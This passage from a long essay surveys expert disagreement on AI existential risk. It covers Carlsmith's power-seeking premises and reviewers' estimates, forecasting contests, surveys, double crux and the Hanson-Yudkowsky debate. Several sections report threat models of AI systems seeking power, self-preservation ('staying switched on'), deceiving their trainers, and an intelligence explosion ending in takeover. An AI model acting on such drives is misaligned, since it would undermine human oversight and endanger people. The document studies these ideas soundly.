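| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 25% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 40% | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 65% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 20% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
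| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall, as stated | 5% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

Aschenbrenner's total is a tenth of Carlsmith's. The two gave identical answers to premises 2, 3 and 4, so the whole gap comes from the other three. Aschenbrenner thought it less than half as likely as Carlsmith did that APS systems would arrive by 2070, and half as likely that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow until humanity lost power. He also gave a 50% chance that a world run by AI systems would not be a catastrophe, since their values might be only slightly wrong, or even better than human ones. He later became known for expecting AGI within a few years. If he had raised premise 1 to 100% and changed nothing else, his total would still have been only 2%. But he would have had some reason to change other answers too, because early arrival leaves researchers less time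 to solve alignment.

Thorstad and Kokotajlo, by contrast, almost agreed about timing, but their overall probabilities differed by a factor of about three million. Thorstad thought it very unlikely that alignment would be the harder task, and doubted that any loss of power would be permanent. He wanted a positive argument that AI systems would tend to seek power at all, and later returned to that question in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Kokotajlo thought that useful warnings might never come and that society would respond badly if they did. Faster AI progress would do almost nothing to bring their views closer, which is easy to miss on a map organised by how soon people expect powerful AI.

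The superforecasters' estimates are more surprising. After three premises their running total is 42%, twice Carlsmith's, so they were more worried than he was about the difficulty of the technical problem. After four premises the totals are close, at 10% for them and 14% for him, so they thought a trillion-dollar AI disaster about as likely as he did. But they gave premise 5 only 5%, where he gave it 40%, because they expected people to contain the disaster.

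Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed with Carlsmith about the same step, but in the opposite direction from the superforecasters. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he argued that an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage is probably close to being able to kill everyone, so the world is unlikely to get such a warning and survive it. He also expected people to waste any warning they got, noting that COVID-19 had cost trillions and governments had still not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but answered that much smaller accidents, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had changed how societies treated nuclear power. Neither precedent is very close to AI. How companies and governments respond to the first serious AI accidents would be better evidence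 for choosing between Soares and the superforecasters.

Finding the step on which they differed did not resolve the disagreement. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view, because their written arguments had not persuaded him, their record on questions several decades ahead was less proven, and he already knew that many thoughtful people rated the risk lower than he did. He also thought premise 6 was largely a question of ethics, where he had less reason to defer to good forecasters.

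### Does splitting an argument lower the answer?

Before the 2016 American primaries, the election forecaster Nate Silver said Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* attributes Silver's mistake to ignoring the dependence between stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this kind of mistake in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

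A simplified case shows what went wrong. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong one has a 90% chance of passing each of three stages while a weak one has a 10% chance. Before the contest starts, the candidate has a 50% chance of passing any given stage, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. The right answer is 36.5%, because a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong and therefore likely to pass the others. The probabilities to multiply are 50% for the first stage, 82% for the second given a pass in the first, and 89% for the third given passes in both. Multiplication is a valid method, but people forget to account for what they would have learned by the later stages.

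Soares suspected Carlsmith of a version of this. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will tend to put each near 50% and end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* made the related complaint that a 5% chance of catastrophe means being 95% confident that none will happen, despite Carlsmith's uncertainty about every premise.

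Soares also objected to Carlsmith's choice to list conditions for catastrophe rather than for survival. One could as easily say that humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and researchers take it seriously. If those conditions had probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be 22.5%. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, similarly thought the report should have focused on reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of on avoiding a catastrophe. His own total for the probability of catastrophe was 30%.

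The reviews offer a partial test, since a few people gave a total that was not the product of their answers. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but he said 65%. Soares's quick answers to the six premises multiply to 69%, but he got 77% using a version with three. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median total was 1%. The total is higher than the product in all three cases, as Soares predicted, though multiplying medians need not reproduce a group's median total even when every member is consistent. Most of the other totals equal the product, so they can't be used as a check. Carlsmith's own three-premise version also gives 5%, but it can't be used as a check either, because he wrote it after getting used to thinking in terms of six. The effect is probably real, but in these cases it is a factor of five at most, which is far too small to explain the gap between Thorstad's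 and Kokotajlo's estimates.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some claims do require many things to go a certain way. For example, a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should be split into parts and their probabilities multiplied. He also pointed out that Soares's survival argument assumes, without stating it, that humanity needs all three conditions, which is clearly not certain. Carlsmith's own argument has a milder version of this weakness, which is why he calls his estimate a lower bound.

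Listing alternatives causes the opposite error, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If six independent routes to disaster each have a true probability of 10%, the chance that at least one occurs is 47%, but someone who gives each route 20% will arrive at 74%. Similarly, someone who gives six required steps 80% each when the truth is 90% will arrive at 26% instead of 53%. An author who wants to avoid both errors should write out the cases for disaster and for survival, each as a list of things that must happen, and then explain why the totals disagree.

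### Joining arguments in one model

Carlsmith suggested another remedy in the same exchange. If an underlying fact would make several premises more likely, the author should turn that fact into a premise. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project did this on a much larger scale. Its members, including David Manheim, Aryeh Englander, Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth, published their model in instalments in 2021 and summarised it in a report in 2022. They built on a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that shows how the main hypotheses in alignment debates depend on each other.

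In MTAIR's model, each box stands for a hypothesis or an intermediate conclusion, and arrows show which boxes affect which others. Separate parts of the model deal with when very capable AI will arrive, whether progress will come in a sudden jump, whether training tends to produce unintended goals, and whether safety research will succeed in time. A single belief can feed into several of these parts. For example, someone who believes intelligence depends on a few simple insights may have to expect both earlier arrival and a faster jump. In a list like Carlsmith's, the author has to remember that connection while choosing each number.

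The drawback is that the model needs many more probabilities. A yes-or-no box with five yes-or-no boxes feeding into it needs 32, one for each combination of answers, and few experts could give 32 considered judgements about a single hypothesis. MTAIR's members published mainly the structure and left most of the collecting of experts' probabilities for later. The model works well as a detailed map of how arguments connect, but it has not produced a set of rival forecasts comparable to the reviews of Carlsmith's report.

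### Paying for arguments

Two funders tried to improve their probability estimates by offering money to anyone who could show they were wrong. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and his associates, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million. It put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15%, assuming that AGI arrived by 2070. The largest prize would go to an entrant who moved that figure below 3% or above 75%. FTX collapsed in November, before the fund could judge the contest. The fund had also initiated the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's premises, which went ahead because Open Philanthropy took over the funding.

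Open Philanthropy held a contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. It asked entrants how likely it was that someone would develop AGI by 2043 and, assuming AGI by 2070, how likely an existential catastrophe from losing control of it would be. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a top prize for an argument from interest rates. They argued that investors would have less reason to save if they expected AI to make everyone far richer soon, and less reason still if they expected it to kill everyone, so either expectation should raise real interest rates. Long-term rates were low, so either markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years or they were badly wrong.

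The other top prize went to Quintin Pope, who criticized an analogy between AI and human evolution. Human abilities grew rapidly after a very long period of slow change, and some people expect AI's abilities to make a similar leap without its alignment keeping up. Pope argued that the human leap happened because culture let people pass on what they learned, which removed a bottleneck peculiar to evolution. AI training doesn't have that bottleneck, he argued, so the human leap is weak evidence that AI will make one. David Wheaton, who won a second prize, argued that a model would probably understand what its trainers want before it developed the long-term goals that would give it a reason to deceive them.

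An entry by a writer using the name Froolow, which won a third prize, used Carlsmith's method. He collected many people's answers to similar premises and ran simulations that drew from the whole spread of answers for each one. The risk was low in most of the simulated worlds, but a small number of very dangerous worlds raised the average. This helps in deciding which kind of world to look for evidence of, but it doesn't reduce the expected harm. When uncertainties about the premises are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so a funder who cares about expected losses would get the same estimate by multiplying the average answers.

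Most of the winners argued that AGI would arrive later or pose less risk, but they may not have changed the funder's probabilities by much. The judges did not accept everything in the entries they chose, and they valued clear arguments even for conclusions they rejected. Others questioned the contest's focus on loss of control. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an analysis addressed to Open Philanthropy, puts the total risk of existential catastrophe from AGI at about 12%. It attributes half of that to other causes, such as AI making other existential risks worse, so it recommends that the funder widen its priorities. Outsiders can make this kind of criticism only if the funder has published its beliefs.

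### Should governments use these numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the numbers are unfit for public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and reissued in October 2026, they argue that forecasters have only three ways to try to convince a sceptic, and that none works here. Forecasters can count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. We can learn little from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a reliable theory. They can do this for asteroid impacts, which are purely physical, by combining theory with past observations, but there is no such theory of how AI and society will develop.

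That leaves personal judgement. People usually defend it by citing a good forecasting record, but such a record is weak evidence of skill with very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen. Scored by the square of the error, they get 0.0001 and 0.000001, a difference too small to notice among their scores on ordinary questions. Yet a government might treat a 1% risk of extinction very differently from a 0.1% risk.

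The estimates can also be very unstable, even when given to two decimal places, a precision that nobody in this field has. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* came a year after the same writer had arrived at 3.38%. For that earlier estimate, the writer multiplied through 11 claims to get about 37.5%, found this too high, and lowered it to allow for bias and factors outside the model.

In their new preface, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments imposing burdens, such as restrictions on releasing open models, based on numbers that no official could justify to the people affected. They make clear that they do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). They also do not accuse anyone of trying to mislead.

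Carlsmith had already accepted much of the criticism of precision. He gave numbers because phrases such as "significant risk" would have left readers unsure what he meant, and he argued that people who try to influence the future are betting on some view of it whether or not they write down a probability. By the same argument, an official who leaves AI unregulated is relying on a judgement that the danger is small, which also cannot be derived from past cases or a validated theory. But this answers only part of the complaint, because in a liberal state those who would restrict what others may do usually have to justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that every choice is a bet and still ask for better evidence before a government uses coercion.

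Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries about existential risk and strongly disagrees with them about AI, but in *Science and speculation* she agrees with them on a surprising amount of this. She compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence because its rules have to work for biased people who don't trust each other. She thinks that if policymakers relaxed their standards of evidence, they would be much more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI well. But those standards work slowly. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and scientists took perhaps eighty years to reach something like a consensus.

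Cotra fears that AI will not allow that much time. In a randomised trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed the tasks they submitted because they didn't want to risk having to do their normal work without AI. Cotra still thinks researchers have a chance of agreeing on enough to support serious technical standards, because there is now so much AI behaviour to study. She doesn't estimate that chance, and her essay doesn't settle what a government should do if the agreement comes too late.

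Some policies don't depend on the extinction figure. Carlsmith and the superforecasters were far apart on the risk of existential catastrophe, but their answers to the first four premises imply a 14% and 10% chance, respectively, that power-seeking AI will do at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Nobody has validated those figures either, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reject them on the same grounds. But an official who wants companies to report accidents, or governments to prepare for them, can argue simply that large accidents are expensive. The reports would also provide evidence about premise 5, where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most.

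## Surveys, interviews and text analysis

An analyst who draws a map decides in advance which groups exist. Researchers can also look for groups in data. They put the same questions to many people, or code what people have said in interviews, and see which answers go together, usually by measuring the correlation between two answers. The correlation is 1 if the answers rise and fall in perfect step, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Beliefs that correlate strongly may belong to one worldview. Researchers may also find that two beliefs they expected to go together don't. But they still choose whom to ask and what to ask, and both choices affect which groups appear.

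### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. He based the questions on 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted with AI experts. He used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments from the interviews, then turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale.

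Respondents who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these two worldviews "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who leaned towards the tool view also wanted AGI sooner and knew less about AI safety research.

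These are clusters of beliefs, and it is less clear that they are camps of people. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level the answers to one account for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents also held beliefs from both clusters. Since 77% said that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said that such risks are overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two clusters could be the ends of one scale from relaxed to worried. The statements also came from arguments between sceptics and worriers, so it isn't surprising that the answers divide along that line. None of the nine statements was about war or who should control AI, so a worldview built around those questions could not have appeared.

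Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that advanced AI systems will pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. (His abstract says only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little.) The least concerned respondents knew the least about such concepts, and Field concludes that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start by explaining the basics. But the concern may have come first, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The few safety researchers in the sample, at most about ten people and mostly from one fellowship, scored high on both knowledge and concern. Finding out whether knowledge causes concern would require teaching the concepts to a random half of a group and then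 comparing how concerned the two halves are.

### Grouping people by how they rank statements

Field correlated statements with each other, but a researcher who wants to find groups of people can correlate the people instead. The psychologist William Stephenson devised Q-methodology for this in the 1930s. The researcher collects a wide range of statements about a subject, cuts them down to a few dozen, and asks each participant to sort them on a grid from "most disagree" to "most agree". The grid usually has few places at the ends and many in the middle, so participants have to decide which statements matter most to them.

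A tiny invented example shows the arithmetic. Three people rank five statements about AI policy from +2 to −2:

| Statement | Anna | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| States should license the training of the largest models | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| Developers should publish safety tests before release | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Governments should pay to retrain workers | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Anyone should be free to release a model openly | −1 | −2 | +2 |
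| Fear of AI is holding back useful products | −2 | −1 | 0 |

With these ranks, the correlation between two people is the sum of the products of their scores, divided by 10. For Anna and Ben it is (2 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 10, or 0.8. For Anna and Chloe it is −0.7, and for Ben and Chloe −0.8. A real study has dozens of participants, and the researcher uses factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few typical rankings that can account for most of the correlations. People whose rankings are close to the same typical ranking form a group. The researcher then infers the group's beliefs from the statements it ranks unusually high or low, and often interviews members about their reasons.

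The forced ranking would help with a problem Maas had with his map. One of his readers identified with ten of the fifteen perspectives, which is easy to do when readers can agree with as many as they like. Ranking them would have made that reader reveal some priorities. A researcher could also turn the claims behind the various maps into statements for participants to rank and see whether three, nine or fifteen groups emerge, though the number of factors to keep is partly a matter of judgement. Q studies usually have small samples chosen for variety, so they can show that a viewpoint exists but not how many people hold it.

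### Asking policy experts

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. In the classic version, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, often until they largely agree. A Policy Delphi is designed to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used this version to study the future of AI governance in Europe. They invited 203 specialists from EU institutions, universities, think tanks and industry. In mid-2024, 29 took part, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second.

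The team asked the panel to rate the same developments twice, once for how likely they were and once for how desirable. The experts thought some of the policies they most wanted, such as giving citizens a greater part in governing AI, were unlikely. People easily confuse the two judgements when they read each other's essays, because a writer who predicts that citizens will have little say can sound as if they approve. The experts also agreed that whether European regulation lasts will depend more on how well authorities implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical detail.

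The panel is too small for its percentages to mean much. The 18% who expected extreme risks from AI within two decades were four people, and only one person from industry answered the second round. To hear a wider range of views, Ojanen and colleagues also let new experts join halfway and did not show the panel the full first-round results. As a result, nobody can tell whether the experts changed their minds after hearing from each other.

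The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran a larger survey between April and June 2026. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Respondents used one slider to predict how widely the ability to build the most advanced AI will have spread by 2035, and another to predict how far countries will follow common rules. More than 80% expected fragmented rules. On capabilities, 46% expected concentration and 54% diffusion, and only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60 out of 100.

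A gap in the middle like this is better evidence of two camps than a set of modest correlations, but the questionnaire's wording may have widened it. One end of the slider in CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, means that two or three actors can build such systems, and the other means that dozens can. The points in between have no description, so a person who expects eight has to guess where to put the slider, and some people may have moved towards an end because they knew what it meant. CFR suggests that one camp expects progress to keep requiring more and more data and computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make advanced models cheap. This is plausible, but the questionnaire has no question about it.

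The makeup of the sample also affected the result. CFR recruited mostly among its own members, and of the respondents who gave their details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older. In the oldest group, 32% expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. If the three main age groups had been weighted equally, the split would have been almost exactly even.

CFR also chose its four possible futures before asking anyone. It crossed the two sliders and named each combination, such as "Contested Hegemony" for concentrated capabilities and fragmented rules. Any two yes-or-no questions produce four combinations, whether or not people hold four views. At least 80% of the respondents fall into the two combinations with fragmented rules.

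Some reported findings also go beyond what respondents were asked. According to CFR's summary, 64% of respondents thought developers would have to fundamentally change how they build AI before the Global South could benefit much. The closest option on the questionnaire was that AI becomes "a general-purpose technology accessible at low cost", which could happen just because existing kinds of model keep getting cheaper.

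### Extracting reasons from conversations

Surveys like these record what people believe but usually reveal little about why. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the reasons in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used several language models together to find each conclusion a speaker reached about AI and reconstruct the premises behind it. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic. When two conclusions were inconsistent, the models identified the premises that clashed and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved.

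On existential risk, for example, they compared Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy argues that guaranteeing control of a superintelligence would require extremely complex software that stays free of bugs for a century or more. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they differ on how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The disagreement between Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman is of a different kind. Huberman disputes whether feeling less lonely because of an artificial partner is the good that people want from a relationship, though he doesn't dispute Kuyda's evidence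 that the companions reduce loneliness.

Koçak and colleagues found that disagreements about existential risk and about jobs came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about causes, while values and definitions played a much larger part in disagreements about human relationships. Opposing sides seldom differed about current facts, although claims about these made up 41% of all premises. Optimists and pessimists also often reached conclusions that could both be true, especially about jobs and relationships. The models classified 82% of 9,182 pairs of conclusions about existential risk as incompatible, but only 37% of 2,358 pairs about jobs and 26% of 1,030 pairs about relationships.

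The result on existential risk is some evidence against the Cosmos Institute's view that philosophical differences underlie every argument about AI, but it is not conclusive. People's stated reasons may not be their real ones, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge. Speakers also tend to leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises, compared with about 5% of the forecasts, by assuming that each speaker's argument was meant to be coherent. If the models missed some values, a dispute would look more factual than it is. Two human coders checked the chains for a sample of thirty speakers, which guards against the cruder errors. Using several models also helps, though models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

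Judging whether two conclusions conflict can be just as difficult. LeCun concluded that people can manage catastrophic risks through gradual development and countermeasures, while Yampolskiy concluded that control is effectively unsolvable because nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Someone could accept Yampolskiy's point about guarantees and still think the risk is manageable, as most people do with air travel. The percentages also describe pairs of conclusions rather than people, so a guest who stated many conclusions counts many times. One podcast host chose all the guests.

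### The same scenarios for everyone

A forecast of AI's effects on the economy combines a belief about what AI will be able to do with a belief about what will happen as a result. Suppose Dana expects the economy to grow by 2.2% a year and Eli expects 3.0%. They could arrive at these forecasts by disagreeing only about AI progress or only about its effects. In the first case, both might expect 4% growth if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, but Dana gives rapid progress a 10% chance and Eli gives it 50%. In the second, both might give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth otherwise, but Dana expects 3% growth if it happens and Eli expects 7%.

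To tell these apart, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked everyone for forecasts conditional on the same three scenarios (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

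The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone has adopted it. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days. Participants gave each scenario a probability, forecast the economy under each, and made overall forecasts that accounted for all their uncertainty. The economists' answers are below, with means for the probabilities and medians for the forecasts.

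| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Workers' share of output, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Median household income, 2050 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 | $93,175 |

In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 55.0% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62% today. In the slow scenario the figure was 59.2%, and Karger and colleagues attribute the difference, roughly 10 million people, to AI. The median economist also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth in the rapid scenario, as they last did in the late 1930s. These changes are large, but all have precedents. The groups differed more about growth in the late 2040s. In the rapid scenario, the median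 economist expected 3.5% a year, the median superforecaster 4.0%, the median member of the public 4.5% and the median AI expert 5.3%. No group's median came near the 30% that some writers on explosive growth have discussed.

Economists mostly explained their modest forecasts by the time it takes for a technology to spread, and often cited electricity, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, not about the economics. To test this, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, pooled the distributions and divided the total variance, a measure of spread, into four parts:

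| Source of the spread | GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about outcomes within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

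Most of the spread in economists' growth forecasts arises because individual economists are very unsure of their own predictions. Disagreement between economists about AI's effects accounts for about fifty times as much of the spread as disagreement about AI progress.

The comparison somewhat understates disagreement about AI progress. Participants gave a full range of outcomes only for the rapid scenario and overall, so Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the calculation counts this as a disagreement about effects. For growth in the 2020s, the error is probably small. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. Growth differs by only 0.6 percentage points between slow and moderate progress, so moving from one end of that range to the other would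 change an economist's forecast by about a quarter of a point. By comparison, the middle half of the overall forecasts ranged from 2.0% to 3.0%.

The figures for 2050 are harder to interpret because the scenarios stop at 2030. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may disagree widely about AI in 2045, and the calculation counts that as disagreement about effects too. This may partly explain why disagreement within scenarios makes up 39.7% of the spread in the 2050 labour force forecasts but only 11.6% in those for 2030. Karger and colleagues raise a related concern, that respondents may have pictured different mixtures of abilities under the same label. They think this had little effect, since those who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

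The result also doesn't settle the dispute between Kokotajlo's team and Narayanan and Kapoor. The rapid scenario stops well short of the superintelligence in AI 2027, and Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may not include people with the most extreme expectations of fast progress. They contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% finished the survey. They adjusted the economists' results because participants were younger and more often European than those invited. The survey pages also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards past values. A later comparison does support their conclusion. In February 2026, a separate expert panel whose forecasts FRI tracks over time gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made much the same economic forecasts.

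People's forecasts also explained little of the difference in the policies they favoured. Economists and the public made broadly similar overall forecasts, but 57.1% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. Economists thought the guarantee would do the most of the six policies in the survey to keep people in the labour force, but they preferred to pay for retraining, which 71.8% of them supported. The two groups must differ about something else, such as the costs of a job guarantee or the proper role of government, so better forecasts of AI would probably not lead them to agree on policy.

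### Placing yourself

Members of the public can now compare their views with other people's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the Karger study, comes with a tool that shows users how their forecasts differ from economists'. Users can also map their worldview by answering questions in *How will AI change our future?*, on the website Doom or Bloom, and compare it with those of public figures, including Yudkowsky, Narayanan and Andreessen.

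Such tools are a quick way to discover a disagreement with someone you thought you agreed with, but two people can hold the same position between doom and bloom for different reasons. The home page of Doom or Bloom lists Ed Zitron, who thinks the AI industry is badly overhyped, straight after Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence. If the order reflects their scores, the site rates them as about equally gloomy, though their reasons are nearly opposite. The site also has a label for "civilizational change", which might separate them. Users' results can't show how common each view is, because people who seek out a quiz about AI worldviews are unlikely to be typical of the public.

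## Debates and jointly written statements

Two people who talk or write to each other can ask for the reasons that a quiz score leaves out, and each can correct the other's account of their view. In 2021, for example, Yudkowsky published a fictional dialogue arguing that forecasts of transformative AI based on the computation brains use, like Ajeya Cotra's, are useless. According to a summary by MIRI, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's report was meant to give a soft upper bound on the date, not a best guess, and that it did not assume AGI would come from present methods. Yudkowsky could still attack the upper bound, but he would need a different argument.

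### Double crux

CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, teaches a procedure called double crux for finding a shared crux. The two people look for a second statement that they also disagree about, and that matters so much to both of them that either would switch sides on the original question if they turned out to be wrong about it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement, which may just be a difference in probability.
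2. Operationalise it by defining the terms and choosing a specific case. Where possible, argue about what to do, since that is easier to settle than what to believe.
3. Look for cruxes, first separately and then together, and compare lists.
4. Test each candidate by imagining that the answer is known and asking whether it would really change your mind.
5. Repeat, treating the crux as the new disagreement.

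Suppose Nora wants governments to regulate how AI companies use their own models, and Omar does not. They narrow this down to whether a company should have to let outsiders test a new model for two weeks before its own researchers may use it. Nora's reasons include the claim that companies' own testers miss serious problems, and Omar's include the claim that they rarely do. When Omar imagines outsiders finding a serious problem, he notices that he would still oppose the rule if the problem could do no harm until the model was on sale, so this disagreement is not a shared crux. They settle on a narrower statement, that at least two of the next ten models outsiders test will have a flaw that the company missed and that could have done serious damage inside the company. They agree that the rule is worth having if this is true and not otherwise.

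Nora and Omar still disagree about what the tests will find. But in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien counts the procedure as a success once both people accept the same if-then statements, because they can then look for evidence together. Sabien also says no one has formally studied the method yet, so it may work no better than any other patient conversation.

The definition is hard to meet because few opinions depend on a single fact. If Nora has three independent reasons for wanting the tests, she can lose one and keep her opinion. CFAR advises people in this position to say so and carry on as best they can. The method also assumes that the question has a true answer, so it helps less when people disagree about how much freedom companies should have. One of Sabien's readers pointed out that people who practise double crux tend to search their own heads for cruxes when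 they should be learning about the subject. The reader compared them to people with no medical training trying to decide whether a surgeon is cutting correctly without opening a book on surgery. Nora and Omar could easily make this mistake if neither knows how companies test their models.

### Passing for the other side

In a post for Econlib (2011), the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an ideological Turing test to measure how well people understand their opponents. It is named after the test in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. Caplan was responding to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman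 would then do the same among libertarians.

The judges have to hold the view being imitated. One reader suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals much more easily than conservatives. A member of the AI Futures Project posing as Narayanan might convince colleagues by predicting that AI progress is about to stall. People who share Narayanan's view would notice the mistake, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if progress continues.

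Caplan also thought the results would be evidence about the views themselves, since a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it well and still reject it. This would not help much if people on both sides of a dispute can pass. Passing may also depend more on a person's surroundings than on their open-mindedness. As another reader observed, people with minority views learn the majority's views just by living among them.

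In an easier version, which needs no judges or impostors, each speaker interviews the other and then must restate the other's position to that person's satisfaction. The Long Now Foundation held debates in this format, according to a reader's comment on Econlib. Both kinds of test measure understanding, so two people could pass and be no closer to agreement.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion on the blog Overcoming Bias. Haggstrom (2013) uses this term for a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it can take over the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours. Yudkowsky thought this a serious possibility and Hanson was sceptical. MIRI later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

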